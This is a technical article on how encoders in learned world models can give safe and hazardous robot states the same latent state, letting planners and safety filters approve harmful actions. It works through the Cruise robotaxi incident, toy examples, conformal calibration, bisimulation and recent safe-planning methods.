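# Planning and safety checks in learned latent models that cannot tell safe states from hazardous ones

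## How planning and safety checking work inside a learned model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, so a robot can use it to compare many possible actions before carrying out any of them. In many world models, an encoder, usually a neural network, first compresses the sensor data into a latent state, which is a list of numbers. The model then predicts how that list will change, rather than predicting camera images directly. Planning and safety checking both use the latent state. This makes it practical to plan from images, but if the encoder gives a safe situation and a hazardous one the same latent state, nothing computed from that state can tell them apart. A plan can then look good and pass a safety check even though it leads to harm.

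### A robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath

A road accident shows the same structure in a simpler system. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her at about 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed these events from the car's data in a root-cause analysis released by Cruise (2024).

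The taxi's collision software used the tracks of nearby objects from the moments before contact to classify an impact as front, rear, left or right. The pedestrian lay on the road, where the lidar (laser ranging) sensors that supplied those tracks could detect only her raised leg, bent out toward the next lane, and the software recorded a side impact. It therefore chose a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane, instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The taxi was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map ruled out stopping there, so it drove on.

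Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Given the label, the car did what its designers had specified. But a side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected the legs without classifying or tracking them. The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which triggered a separate fault response. Koopman (2024) writes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that without this response, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Cruise recalled the software on 950 units. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the corrected software would have kept the taxi where it was.

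The comparison with learned models is limited because engineers designed the impact label by hand, and "front" was one of its possible values. It still applies in that the rule for choosing a response worked from a short summary of the collision. A person under the bumper had produced the same summary as a knock on the door, so the rule could not give them different responses.

### From an observation to a plan

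A learned model summarizes its observations in a latent state *z* = *E*(*o*), where *o* is an observation or a short history of observations and *E* is the encoder. A second learned function, the latent dynamics, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Applying this function repeatedly gives a predicted future for a sequence of actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that the latent state need not equal the physical state. It is a learned statistic of the history, and whether it is good enough depends on the question it is used to answer.

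A planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted outcome has the lowest cost. In a common set-up the user supplies an image of the goal, which the encoder turns into a goal latent *z*<sub>g</sub>. The planner samples a batch of random action sequences, predicts where each one ends, and ranks them by the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal:

*J* = ‖*ẑ*<sub>final</sub> − *z*<sub>g</sub>‖²

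The planner then keeps the best few action sequences, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats, a procedure called the cross-entropy method. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) uses 30 rounds of 300 sequences, with the best 30 in each round shaping the next, so one decision requires 9,000 predicted futures. The robot carries out the first part of the best sequence, takes a new observation and plans again.

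Replanning lets the robot correct errors that show up in the next latent state, but not errors in a quantity that the latent state doesn't capture. The cost function *J* uses even less information. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes that the distance to the goal latent alone decides the ranking of plans. Since *J* depends only on the final latent state, damage along the way doesn't affect the cost unless it changes that state. Even then, the effect may be small. The basic cost in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) averages over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, so a change confined to one patch affects only 1/256 of the terms.

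### From a latent state to a verdict

The planner's cost function expresses the task, and a separate component is usually responsible for avoiding hazards. A hazard is a physical state, or an action taken in one, that violates the safety requirement or leads unavoidably to a violation. A safety classifier learns from logged examples labeled safe or unsafe and returns a score for how likely a hazard is. A safety filter uses that score to accept the proposed action or replace it with a backup action, such as braking.

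*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes two common types of safety filter. The first rolls the latent dynamics forward under the proposed actions, computes a failure probability at each predicted state, and switches to the backup if any probability reaches a threshold. The second, a value-based filter, learns in advance to estimate the worst future outcome as a single number.

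Replacing an action helps only if the backup works. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the exact condition. A state is recoverable if the backup, started there, avoids failure for *H* steps and ends in a set of failure-free states that it never leaves. For a cart, that set might be the states in which it is standing still. A filter that knows the physical state accepts an action if it leads to a recoverable state, and applies the backup otherwise. From a recoverable state, the backup leads to another recoverable state. After one step of braking, the cart can complete the remaining *H* − 1 steps and then take one more inside the final set, which again makes *H* steps. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one as long as the filter's checks are correct.

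That argument is about physical states, while a latent filter has only *z* and the proposed action to go on.

### A cart, a crate and four states

In a small example, a cart stands at one end of a track, with a loading dock at the other. A crate of glass may lie on the track, low enough for the cart to roll over it without slowing. The action "drive" takes the cart to the dock, and "brake" leaves it where it is. The safety requirement is that the glass stays whole. The encoder keeps only the cart's position.

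| State | Situation | Latent state | After "drive" | After "brake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cart at the start, track clear | 0 | C | A |
| B | Cart at the start, crate on the track | 0 | D | B |
| C | Cart at the dock, nothing broken | 1 | C | C |
| D | Cart at the dock, crate crushed | 1 | D | D |

The fiber of a latent state is the set of physical states that the encoder maps to it. Here the fiber of 0 is {A, B} and the fiber of 1 is {C, D}. Two states are merged if they share a fiber and one is safe and the other hazardous. C and D are merged because the glass is whole in one and broken in the other. A and B are merged for driving, because "drive" is safe from A and hazardous from B.

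A wide fiber, meaning a large set of states that the encoder maps to the same latent state, does not by itself make safety checks wrong. If the encoder had dropped only the colour of the cart, every verdict could still be right. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish information that suffices for a task from information that suffices for safety, since two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that matters for choosing a safe action.

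Suppose the cart is in state B, with the crate in front of it, and the planner's goal is an image of the cart at the dock. The current latent state is 0 and the goal latent is 1. The latent dynamics predict 1 for "drive", so its squared distance from the goal is (1 − 1)² = 0. They predict 0 for "brake", so its squared distance is (0 − 1)² = 1. The planner returns "drive" because it has the smaller distance.

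Suppose the safety filter's classifier learned from 100 logged drives from the start, 98 from A and 2 from B. All 100 give it the same input, latent state 0 with action "drive", so the best probability it can return is the overall hazard rate, 0.02. A filter that refuses at 0.5 or more therefore accepts the drive from B, and the cart crushes the crate. A filter with access to the physical state would have braked, because D is a failure.

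Afterwards, nothing inside the model indicates a mistake. The encoder maps D to 1, as the latent dynamics predicted. The latent-model error is the gap between how the encoded true state moves and how the latent dynamics predict it will move, and here it is exactly zero. The distance to the goal is also zero, so the run was a success by the model's own measure. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a continuous system that also has an exact latent model and a false report of safety.

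Changing the threshold does not fix the filter. At 0.01, it correctly rejects the drive from B but also wrongly rejects the drive from A. In their study of conservatism, Mootz and colleagues make the general point that any function of the latent state and the action gives the same output for both members of such a pair, so it is wrong about at least one. A larger classifier or a longer search does not change this, because the inputs are identical.

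### Three places where the hazard can go missing

The same broken crate could have had a different cause, and the cause determines the repair.

The observation may not show the hazard. If the camera is too high to see the crate, A and B produce the same image and no encoder can tell them apart. Fixing this requires new information, such as data from another sensor or an earlier view of the track. Kim and colleagues call it an *estimation gap* when current observations do not show whether the system is violating its constraint. Their example is a pan seen through an ordinary colour camera, which does not measure temperature.

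Alternatively, the image shows the crate but the encoder drops it. A second encoder that works from the same image could then keep that information. Let *g*(*x*) be the observation that a physical state *x* produces, so that its latent state is *E*(*g*(*x*)). Two states that give the same observation must have the same latent state, but states that give different observations can also share one. The encoder can therefore merge groups of states that the sensors confuse but cannot split them, so every fiber is a union of such groups.

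Even if the encoder keeps the crate, the latent dynamics can mispredict what happens to it. Suppose the latent state has a second number, which is 1 if there is a crate on the track or under the wheels and 0 if not. The cart in B then has latent state (0, 1), and the filter could in principle reject "drive". But if the dynamics were trained almost entirely on clear tracks, they may predict that "drive" leads to (1, 0), the dock with nothing broken. A filter that relies on this prediction accepts the action. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes this danger: the model predicts benign outcomes for unsafe actions, which delays the intervention just when the robot needs it.

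Unlike the other two, misprediction produces an error that a monitor can measure. After the drive, the encoder returns (1, 1) where the dynamics had predicted (1, 0). Cao and Bansal base their filter on such discrepancies. It forms a set of plausible latent states around the prediction and judges safety by the worst of them. In the cart example, the discrepancy appears only after the glass has broken, but in a longer manoeuvre, early discrepancies could leave time to brake.

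Diagnosing a failure from the outside is harder than this suggests. Kim and colleagues also describe a *prediction gap*, in which a failure is visible once it happens but could not have been predicted from the observations. For example, a robot tilts an opaque bottle, the model predicts no spill, and rice comes out. If no image showed whether the bottle was full, even the best possible dynamics model could only have given the probability of a spill. The failure would look like the result of bad dynamics, but more training on the same images would not have helped.

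### What a failed check looks like

Merged states can spoil a safety check in different ways, and only some of them are dangerous in themselves.

The check may pass regardless. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter in the example accepts every drive from the start. Before the check, the crate was on the track in 2 cases out of 100. Among the cases that pass, it is still there in 2 out of 100. This is a vacuous check, one whose passing carries no information about the hazard. (Model checking has an older notion of vacuity, for a specification that holds for a trivial reason.)

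The term also covers a bound so loose that it certifies no state. A certificate is a function or proof meant to guarantee safety, and one cautious way to build one is to certify only latent states that no unsafe physical state maps to. In the cart example, this excludes latent state 1, because D maps to it. Latent state 0 is certified as long as the cart can brake, so the certificate covers a cart that never leaves the start. If the cart cannot brake, B leads unavoidably to D and counts as unsafe itself. Latent state 0 is then excluded too, and the certified set is empty even though the mathematics is still correct. The system that Mootz and colleagues construct has an empty certified set because every fiber contains an unsafe state. They measure how bad a fiber is by its fiber defect, the largest possible drop in true safety from a reference state to another reachable state on the same fiber.

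The remaining possibility is a filter that refuses nearly everything, as the cart's filter does with a threshold of 0.01. The cart then breaks no glass, at least while the backup works, but it never reaches the dock. This is by far the safest of the failures, and an operator will notice it quickly. But someone has to raise the threshold to get any work done, and where the model has merged safe and hazardous states, a higher threshold lets hazardous actions through along with safe ones.

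### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

So far the thresholds have been arbitrary. Conformal calibration uses held-out examples to set a threshold that limits the probability of a particular kind of error to at most a chosen value. For a safety filter, that error is accepting a hazard as safe.

Suppose an engineer has set aside 99 logged hazards that played no part in training, and wants the filter to accept a new hazard at most 2% of the time. The classifier gives each of the 99 a score, where higher means more dangerous, and the engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. In the version that Mootz and colleagues use for their filters, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, with

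*k* = ⌊*δ*(*n* + 1)⌋ = ⌊0.02 × 100⌋ = 2

where *δ* is the permitted error rate, *n* the number of held-out hazards, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the sorted scores begin 0.03, 0.11, 0.14, the threshold is 0.11. The filter refuses every action that scores 0.11 or more and accepts the rest.

A counting argument explains why this works. If a new hazard is no different in kind from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ties aside). The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is below the second smallest of the 99, which puts it in first or second place, so the chance of acceptance is 2 in 100. The rule needs at least 49 hazards for a 2% level, because with fewer, *k* rounds down to zero. Textbook treatments such as *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) usually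 bound a score from above. For 99 examples and a 2% level, they take the 98th smallest score, which is the same rule counted from the other end.

The guarantee holds however accurate the classifier is and whatever information the encoder kept. This makes the method attractive, but the filter can still be too strict to be useful, as the cart example shows. All 99 held-out hazards there are drives from B, and all of them score 0.02. The second smallest score is therefore 0.02, so the filter refuses any action that scores 0.02 or more. That includes every drive from A, so the cart never moves, even though the guarantee holds. Calibration controls how many hazards get through, but the number of safe actions the filter must refuse to achieve this depends on the latent state.

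The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new case could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. The engineer also has to freeze the encoder and the classifier before looking at the calibration examples. Otherwise, those examples may score better than new hazards, and the ranking argument fails.

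Even where the assumption holds, the 2% is an average over possible calibration sets and over all hazards. If crates made up 1% of hazards, a filter could accept every crate and still meet the 2% limit. The assumption is also doubtful when a planner chooses the actions. The planner searches thousands of sequences for the one with the lowest predicted cost, and the hazards among its choices need not resemble those in a log of random driving. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave a planner's own proposals to future work.

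## Training objectives that let a model discard a hazard

If the encoder discards the information that separates a hazardous state from a safe one, changing the safety check's threshold cannot recover it. The information an encoder keeps depends on the training objective, which is the score that training tries to improve. Many world models learn to predict reward, and many others learn to predict their own next latent state. A model can reach the best possible score on either objective even if its encoder has discarded the information about the hazard.

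### What a reward-trained model may merge

Reward is a number that the designer assigns to each step to indicate progress on the task. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor *γ* per step. Training on these quantities can keep a model from using capacity on details that don't matter to the task. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that a self-driving car must model the road, the signals and other vehicles but not the leaves on nearby trees. A model that learns to reconstruct camera images uses capacity on the leaves anyway.

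MuZero learns the rewards, values and action preferences that a tree search needs, without reconstructing observations. TD-MPC2 controls simulated robots by combining latent dynamics with an estimate of the value beyond the planning horizon. Wang and colleagues note that rewards, tasks and search targets largely determine what information such models preserve.

Bisimulation makes precise which differences between states a planner can ignore without losing reward. It is a way of sorting states into groups. In the form given in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), any two states *x* and *x*′ in the same group must satisfy, for every action *a* and every group *G*,

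*R*(*x*, *a*) = *R*(*x*′, *a*) and *P*(*G* | *x*, *a*) = *P*(*G* | *x*′, *a*)

where *R* is the reward and *P*(*G* | *x*, *a*) is the probability that the next state lies in *G*. The two states can lead to different next states, as long as they reach each group with the same probability. Putting every state in a group of its own meets the definition trivially. The coarsest bisimulation has the largest groups, and an encoder that gives each of these groups a single latent state discards as much as the definition permits.

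Grouping states this way does not harm planning for reward, as induction on the number of steps left shows. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, and each action gives the same immediate reward in every state of a group. Now suppose that with *k* steps left, the best achievable total is the same for all states in a group. With *k* + 1 steps left, taking the same action in any two states of a group gives the same immediate reward and the same probability of reaching each group, so the best total achievable after that action is also the same. The same action is therefore best in both states. With discounting, the argument extends to tasks without an end.

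### Two corridors of equal length

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork where two equally long corridors lead to the same exit, and a bystander stands in one of them. If the robot takes that corridor, it hits the bystander but does not slow down. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from a corridor to the exit and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is *γ* = 0.9. The physical state consists of the robot's position (fork, left corridor, right corridor or exit) and the bystander's corridor, which makes eight states. The coarsest bisimulation divides them into three groups.

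| Latent state | Physical states | Reward for the next move | Value | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Robot at the fork (2 states) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | Robot in either corridor (4 states) | 1 | 1 | 1 if the bystander is in the same corridor, otherwise 0 |
| 2 | Robot at the exit (2 states) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the fork, "left" and "right" both lead to latent state 1, and both have value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the planner's tie-breaking rule determines whether the robot hits the bystander. More reward data would not help, because the collision does not reduce the reward.

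The safety cost takes two values within latent state 1, so it cannot be computed from the latent state alone. As with the cart and the crate, a predictor trained on the finished encoder's output can only return an average, which is the same for both corridors. Penalizing predicted cost therefore leaves the corridors tied, and a strict limit on it rules out both.

*Switching Attention in Time-Varying Environments via Bayesian Inference of Abstractions* (2022) presents a similar case as an advantage. A robot shares its space with two people, and the bisimulation drops the second person's position because it affects neither the reward nor the relative movement of the first person. Errors in locating the second person then cannot degrade the controller's performance, as measured by reward. But if the robot could run into the second person, the controller would have no information with which to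 avoid a collision.

### Could training reveal the loss?

Practical encoders only approximate a bisimulation. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two methods, DeepMDP and Deep Bisimulation for Control, that train the encoder together with a reward predictor and a latent transition model. Freed and colleagues add an adversary, a network that predicts the next latent state from the full history of observations and actions, while the latent dynamics use only the current latent state and action. If the adversary predicts better, the encoder has discarded useful information, and training pushes it to keep more.

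The adversary would not expose the missing hazard in the corridors. Its input includes images of the bystander, but its target is the next latent state, which is 1 whichever corridor the robot enters. The images therefore give it no advantage, and the encoder passes.

The objective does not require the model to discard information about the bystander either. Freed and colleagues note that an encoder that preserves the whole history also satisfies their conditions, and that the pressure to discard information comes from the latent state's limited capacity. A reward-trained model may therefore happen to keep information about the bystander, but its objective does not reward it for doing so.

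*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) ranks bisimulation among the strictest ways of grouping states. Value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identify as the principle behind MuZero and several related systems, is looser. A model is value equivalent to the true environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if both give the same result for the update

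*T*<sub>π</sub>*v*(*x*) = E[*r*(*x*, *a*) + *γv*(*x*′)]

for every policy π and function *v* in the set. Here *a* is the action that the policy picks, and *x*′ is the state that follows.

Under this principle, a model can get the hazard wrong even if its encoder merges no states. For example, a model could keep all eight states but swap the corridors, predicting the right corridor for "left" and the left corridor for "right". The reward-based value function gives both corridors the same value, and any function that does so produces the same update in this model as in the true one. The model is therefore value equivalent, but it predicts a collision for the safe action and a clear path for the action that leads to the bystander.

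Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models. With *n* states, *A* actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, the set of value-equivalent transition models has dimension at most *n*(*nA* − *mk*). In the corridors, *n* = 8 and *A* = 2, and reward-based values supply at most three independent functions, one for each group. Even with two independent policies, the bound is 8 × (16 − 6) = 80, and reducing it to zero takes eight independent functions. But a single function that separates the corridors correctly, such as expected safety cost, excludes the swapped model.

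### Adding a predictor of safety cost

Separating the corridors takes only one more number per step, a cost. If bisimulation requires equal cost as well as equal reward, the corridor group splits into "collision" and "clear". The fork group then has to split too, because "left" leads to a collision from one fork state and to a clear corridor from the other. This gives five groups instead of three, and the planner can avoid the bystander.

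*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to DreamerV3, a world model that learns to reconstruct observations and predict rewards. It adds a predictor of safety cost, trained jointly with the rest of the model. One version samples 500 action sequences of 15 steps and predicts the reward and cost of each. If enough sequences stay below a cost limit, it ranks those by reward. Otherwise, it ranks the whole batch by lowest cost. Another version trains a policy on imagined futures, with a penalty that grows while predicted cost exceeds the limit.

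The main tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark in which small robots drive to goals, push a box or press buttons. Robots incur cost for touching pillars, vases or moving objects and for entering marked hazard zones. Huang and colleagues ran five tasks from camera images, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 2 per episode. They avoided a limit of zero because the cost predictor can return small positive values even in safe states, so a zero limit could block every plan.

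The policy-training version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method with safety constraints, and its safety cost was 94.3% lower. On a simulated Formula One circuit, its average cost was 0.43, compared with 56.36 for DreamerV3, but its reward was also lower, at 25.3 compared with 32.2. In a car-racing game where the cost counted wheel skids, cost fell from 580.1 to 0.04, while reward fell only from 775.1 to 763.1.

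SafeDreamer also reconstructs its observations, so these gains do not come from cost labels alone. Without the reconstruction loss, SafeDreamer failed to reduce cost on one task. A larger latent state helped on a harder task, and giving unsafe examples more weight could also help. Violations are rare in the data, so cost labels alone may be too sparse to train an encoder to represent obstacles.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) later introduced SPOWL, which adds cost predictors to a model based on TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 does not reconstruct observations. In the paper's comparison, every method trained for 5 million steps on numerical observations, including distance readings, instead of images. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode for four of the seven tasks.

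| Task | TD-MPC2, no safety cost (reward / cost) | SafeDreamer (reward / cost) | SPOWL (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |

TD-MPC2's results look much like the corridor case. PointGoal2 has more obstacles than PointGoal1, and TD-MPC2's cost there is more than three times as high, but its reward hardly changes. These results don't show whether the latent state had lost information about the obstacles, because a planner with no cost to minimize would drive through them either way.

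SPOWL removes most of the cost in all four tasks. It loses little reward on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, but half on PointGoal2. Latyshev and colleagues also found that adding a reconstruction loss lowered reward without improving safety. Huang and colleagues found the opposite, and the inputs may explain the difference. Distance readings already give the positions of obstacles, while an encoder has to learn to extract them from an image.

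### Hazards that nobody labelled

Training a cost predictor pushes the encoder to keep only the hazards that the labels cover, and that coverage can be arbitrary. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that the benchmark's PointGoal1 task contains eight hazard zones and one vase, which the robot may touch at no cost. PointGoal2 has ten vases, and touching any of them is a violation. The safety labels in PointGoal1 therefore don't train a model to keep the vase. The racing game's cost covers only skids, so a car that leaves the track without skidding incurs none. In MetaDrive, another driving simulator that Huang and colleagues used, leaving the road incurs a cost.

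Labels can also be too coarse. Huang and colleagues combined all safety requirements into a single cost. If breaking a vase and hitting a person both have a cost of 1, an encoder can represent them identically and still predict the cost perfectly.

Someone also has to obtain the labels. SPOWL learned from its own violations, with an average safety cost of 0.0133 per step on PointGoal1, or about 66,000 over the 5 million training steps. Those violations were harmless in a simulator, but collecting data this way around real bystanders would be unacceptable.

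### Predicting the next latent state

Reward can be as scarce as cost. If a log contains no reward, all its states are bisimilar and a single latent state can represent them all. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) avoid this problem by learning to predict their own next latent state, without rewards, labels or image reconstruction. An encoder that maps every observation to the same constant would make this prediction trivially perfect, a failure called collapse. Designers therefore add a regularizer, a second loss term that keeps the latent states spread out. One regularizer, SIGReg, takes random one-dimensional projections of the latent states and penalizes any departure from a standard normal distribution.

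*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this objective need not preserve everything, even though it is not tied to any task. The proofs concern linear systems, in which the next state is *Ax* + *Ba* for a state *x* and an action *a*. Here, an unstable mode is a direction in which a deviation grows or persists if left uncorrected, like the tilt of a balanced pole. Let *F* be the matrix that maps physical states to latent states, ignoring a constant shift.

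Lemma 1 assumes that actions can correct every unstable mode and that the sensors reveal the full state over time. A controller that uses only latent states can then stabilize the system if and only if there is no nonzero direction *v* with

*Av* = *λv*, *Fv* = 0 and |*λ*| ≥ 1

Such a direction rules out stabilization. Suppose two runs start from states that differ by *v*. These states have the same latent state, so the controller picks the same action for both. After *t* steps the runs differ by *λ*<sup>*t*</sup>*v*, which *F* also maps to zero, so the controller still picks identical actions. The difference does not shrink, so the controller cannot bring both runs to rest. If no such direction exists, an observer can estimate the physical state from the latent history, with an error that shrinks over time, and pass the estimate to an ordinary feedback controller.

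Lemma 2 states that, for some systems and data, the prediction loss and SIGReg both reach their minimum with an encoder that discards every unstable mode. Two coordinates are enough to show this:

*u*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 1.2*u*<sub>*t*</sub> + *a*<sub>*t*</sub>

*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 0.5*s*<sub>*t*</sub> + *a*<sub>*t*</sub>

Suppose the encoder keeps only *s*, so that *z* = *s*. The latent dynamics 0.5*z* + *a* then predict the next latent state exactly. If *s* starts with a standard normal distribution and the logged actions are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 0.75, the variance of the next *s* is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 = 1. The distribution of *s* therefore stays standard normal, which keeps SIGReg at its minimum too. Neither loss depends on the unstable coordinate *u*, which the encoder has discarded.

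Without any action, a *u* of 0.01 grows to about 0.38 in 20 steps (a factor of 1.2<sup>20</sup> ≈ 38). Meanwhile, *s* shrinks to about a millionth of its starting value, so the system appears to be at rest in the latent state.

A planner can make matters worse. Suppose *s* = 1, *u* = 0 and the goal latent is 0. A planner that looks one step ahead chooses *a* = −0.5, which takes *z* to 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0 but also moves *u* to −0.5. The planner then chooses *a* = 0 at every later step, and *u* reaches about −16 by step 20. The latent-model error and the distance to the goal are both zero from the first step onward.

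Lemma 2 shows only that training can end this way, so Toso and colleagues tested whether it does by training an encoder with a one-number latent state on a similar system, with factors of 1.25 and 0.85. In their data, starting deviations had a standard deviation of 0.3 along the stable direction but only 0.01 along the unstable one, because an operator who avoids accidents seldom records large deviations in a dangerous direction. The trained model's estimate of the unstable direction was far off, and the controller built from the model failed to stabilize the system.

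### Recovering the actions from the endpoints

Toso and colleagues propose a remedy called endpoint inverse dynamics. It adds a network that receives the first and last latent states of a window of *H* steps and is trained to reconstruct the *H* actions in between. The training loss includes this network's squared error, either in place of SIGReg or alongside it.

In the two-coordinate system, a window of one step would not be enough, because *a*<sub>0</sub> = *s*<sub>1</sub> − 0.5*s*<sub>0</sub> and an encoder that keeps only *s* can recover it. With two steps, that encoder has one equation for two unknown actions:

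*s*<sub>2</sub> − 0.25*s*<sub>0</sub> = 0.5*a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>

The unstable coordinate supplies another:

*u*<sub>2</sub> − 1.44*u*<sub>0</sub> = 1.2*a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.7*a*<sub>0</sub> on the right, which gives *a*<sub>0</sub> and then *a*<sub>1</sub>. To recover both actions exactly, the encoder has to keep a second number.

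Theorem 1 generalizes this. If the logged actions vary enough and a linear decoder recovers them exactly, every nonzero direction that actions can reach within *H* steps has a nonzero image under *F*. If those directions include all unstable modes, the condition in Lemma 1 holds. A second theorem shows that, under further assumptions, the effects of actions over long windows concentrate in the unstable directions. In the example, the first action's effect after *H* steps is 1.2<sup>*H*−1</sup> on *u* but only 0.5<sup>*H*−1</sup> on *s*.

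Exact recovery is possible only if the number of action values in the window exceeds neither the dimension of the latent state nor that of the physical state. The experiments did not always meet this condition. In PointMaze, a simulated maze, each step has two action values, so a three-step window has six unknowns, but the physical state has only four dimensions. Toso and colleagues therefore use the loss to encourage the model to keep the right information, without requiring the loss to reach zero.

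They tested the method on three simulated tasks. The encoders received images and direct measurements of the robot's state. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole for 300 steps. A linear controller designed from the learned dynamics succeeded in none of ten trials with SIGReg and in all ten with endpoint inverse dynamics. But with the SIGReg models, the cross-entropy planner also succeeded in all ten trials, and a gradient-based planner succeeded in nine or ten.

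The encoder probably kept the unstable mode, since the planners balanced the pole. By the argument behind Lemma 1, which applies approximately near the upright position, no controller could have done so without that information. Inaccurate latent dynamics near that position better explain the linear controller's failure. CartPole therefore shows that the remedy improves the dynamics, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training had merged the states.

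The difference was larger in Walker2D, where a two-legged robot has to keep walking. Planning with endpoint inverse dynamics moved the robot forward 9.15 m on average, compared with 0.06 m and 0.66 m for two SIGReg models and 14.43 m for planning in the true simulator. The robot did not walk as well as it did with simulator planning, since its torso ended at a height of 0.92 m instead of 1.21 m. In PointMaze, which has no mode that grows without control, the cross-entropy planner succeeded in nine or ten of ten trials with endpoint inverse dynamics and in nine with SIGReg.

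### What actions cannot move

Endpoint inverse dynamics preserves information about what actions can change, which may not include a fixed obstacle. If the example also includes a third coordinate, the obstacle's position *o*, with *o*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *o*<sub>*t*</sub>, then knowing *o* does not help recover the actions, so an encoder can drop it and still minimize every loss. Theorem 1 does not apply because no action affects *o*. Lemma 1 does not apply either, because it assumes that actions can correct every persistent mode.

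An obstacle that blocks the robot would leave some trace, because the same push would produce less movement, but the crate in the cart example does not slow the cart and so would leave none. In a maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, a latent state trained with this remedy did lose information about an obstacle.

The limitation predates JEPAs. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that an encoder can be optimal for recovering actions and still lack information needed to choose them well. Predicting the current reward as well does not fix this, because two states can have the same reward now but call for different actions. For example, the encoder may lose the colour of a traffic light, which a car cannot change but has to respond to. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant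 Features* (2026) tested such a case with random actions, and the encoder's retention score was only 0.52 for a feature that mattered but that the agent could not influence.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses inverse dynamics to divide the latent state into a part that actions control and a part that they do not. The second part can represent a fixed obstacle, but the division does not guarantee that it will represent any particular one.

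Rakelly and colleagues prove a guarantee for another objective, which maximizes the information that the current latent state and action carry about the next latent state. If the data cover every state and optimization is perfect, the resulting encoder supports optimal decisions for any reward that depends on the state, so it would also support a safety cost defined later. JEPA training lacks this guarantee because its prediction loss can be zero even when the encoder keeps only one predictable coordinate, whereas the information objective generally increases with each additional predictable coordinate. However, the latent state must then also encode predictable details that no task needs, which reward-trained models were designed to avoid.

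## A pan of wax and a bottle of rice: hazards the camera does not show

No training objective can preserve information that does not reach the encoder. A colour camera cannot show how hot a pan is or whether an opaque bottle contains anything. Kim and colleagues set up both situations with a real robot arm to test how a safety filter behaves when the camera does not show the hazard. The filter they used for the pan had already worked well on hazards visible to a camera.

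### Learning which states are past saving

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced that filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The filter builds on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. Engineers had applied the method mainly to collisions, using a few physical variables and hand-written equations of motion. Nakamura and colleagues applied it to the latent states of a world model instead, so the hazard could be something that is easy to recognize in an image but hard to write as an equation, such as a bag spilling its contents.

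A classifier trained on labelled images supplies a margin *ℓ*(*z*), which is positive if the latent state *z* looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure. The margin describes only the present. The value function *V* extends it to the future, by giving the worst margin that the system will meet even if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

*V*(*z*) = min{*ℓ*(*z*), max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*z*′)}

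Here *z*′ is the latent state that the dynamics predict after action *a*. If the value is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure.

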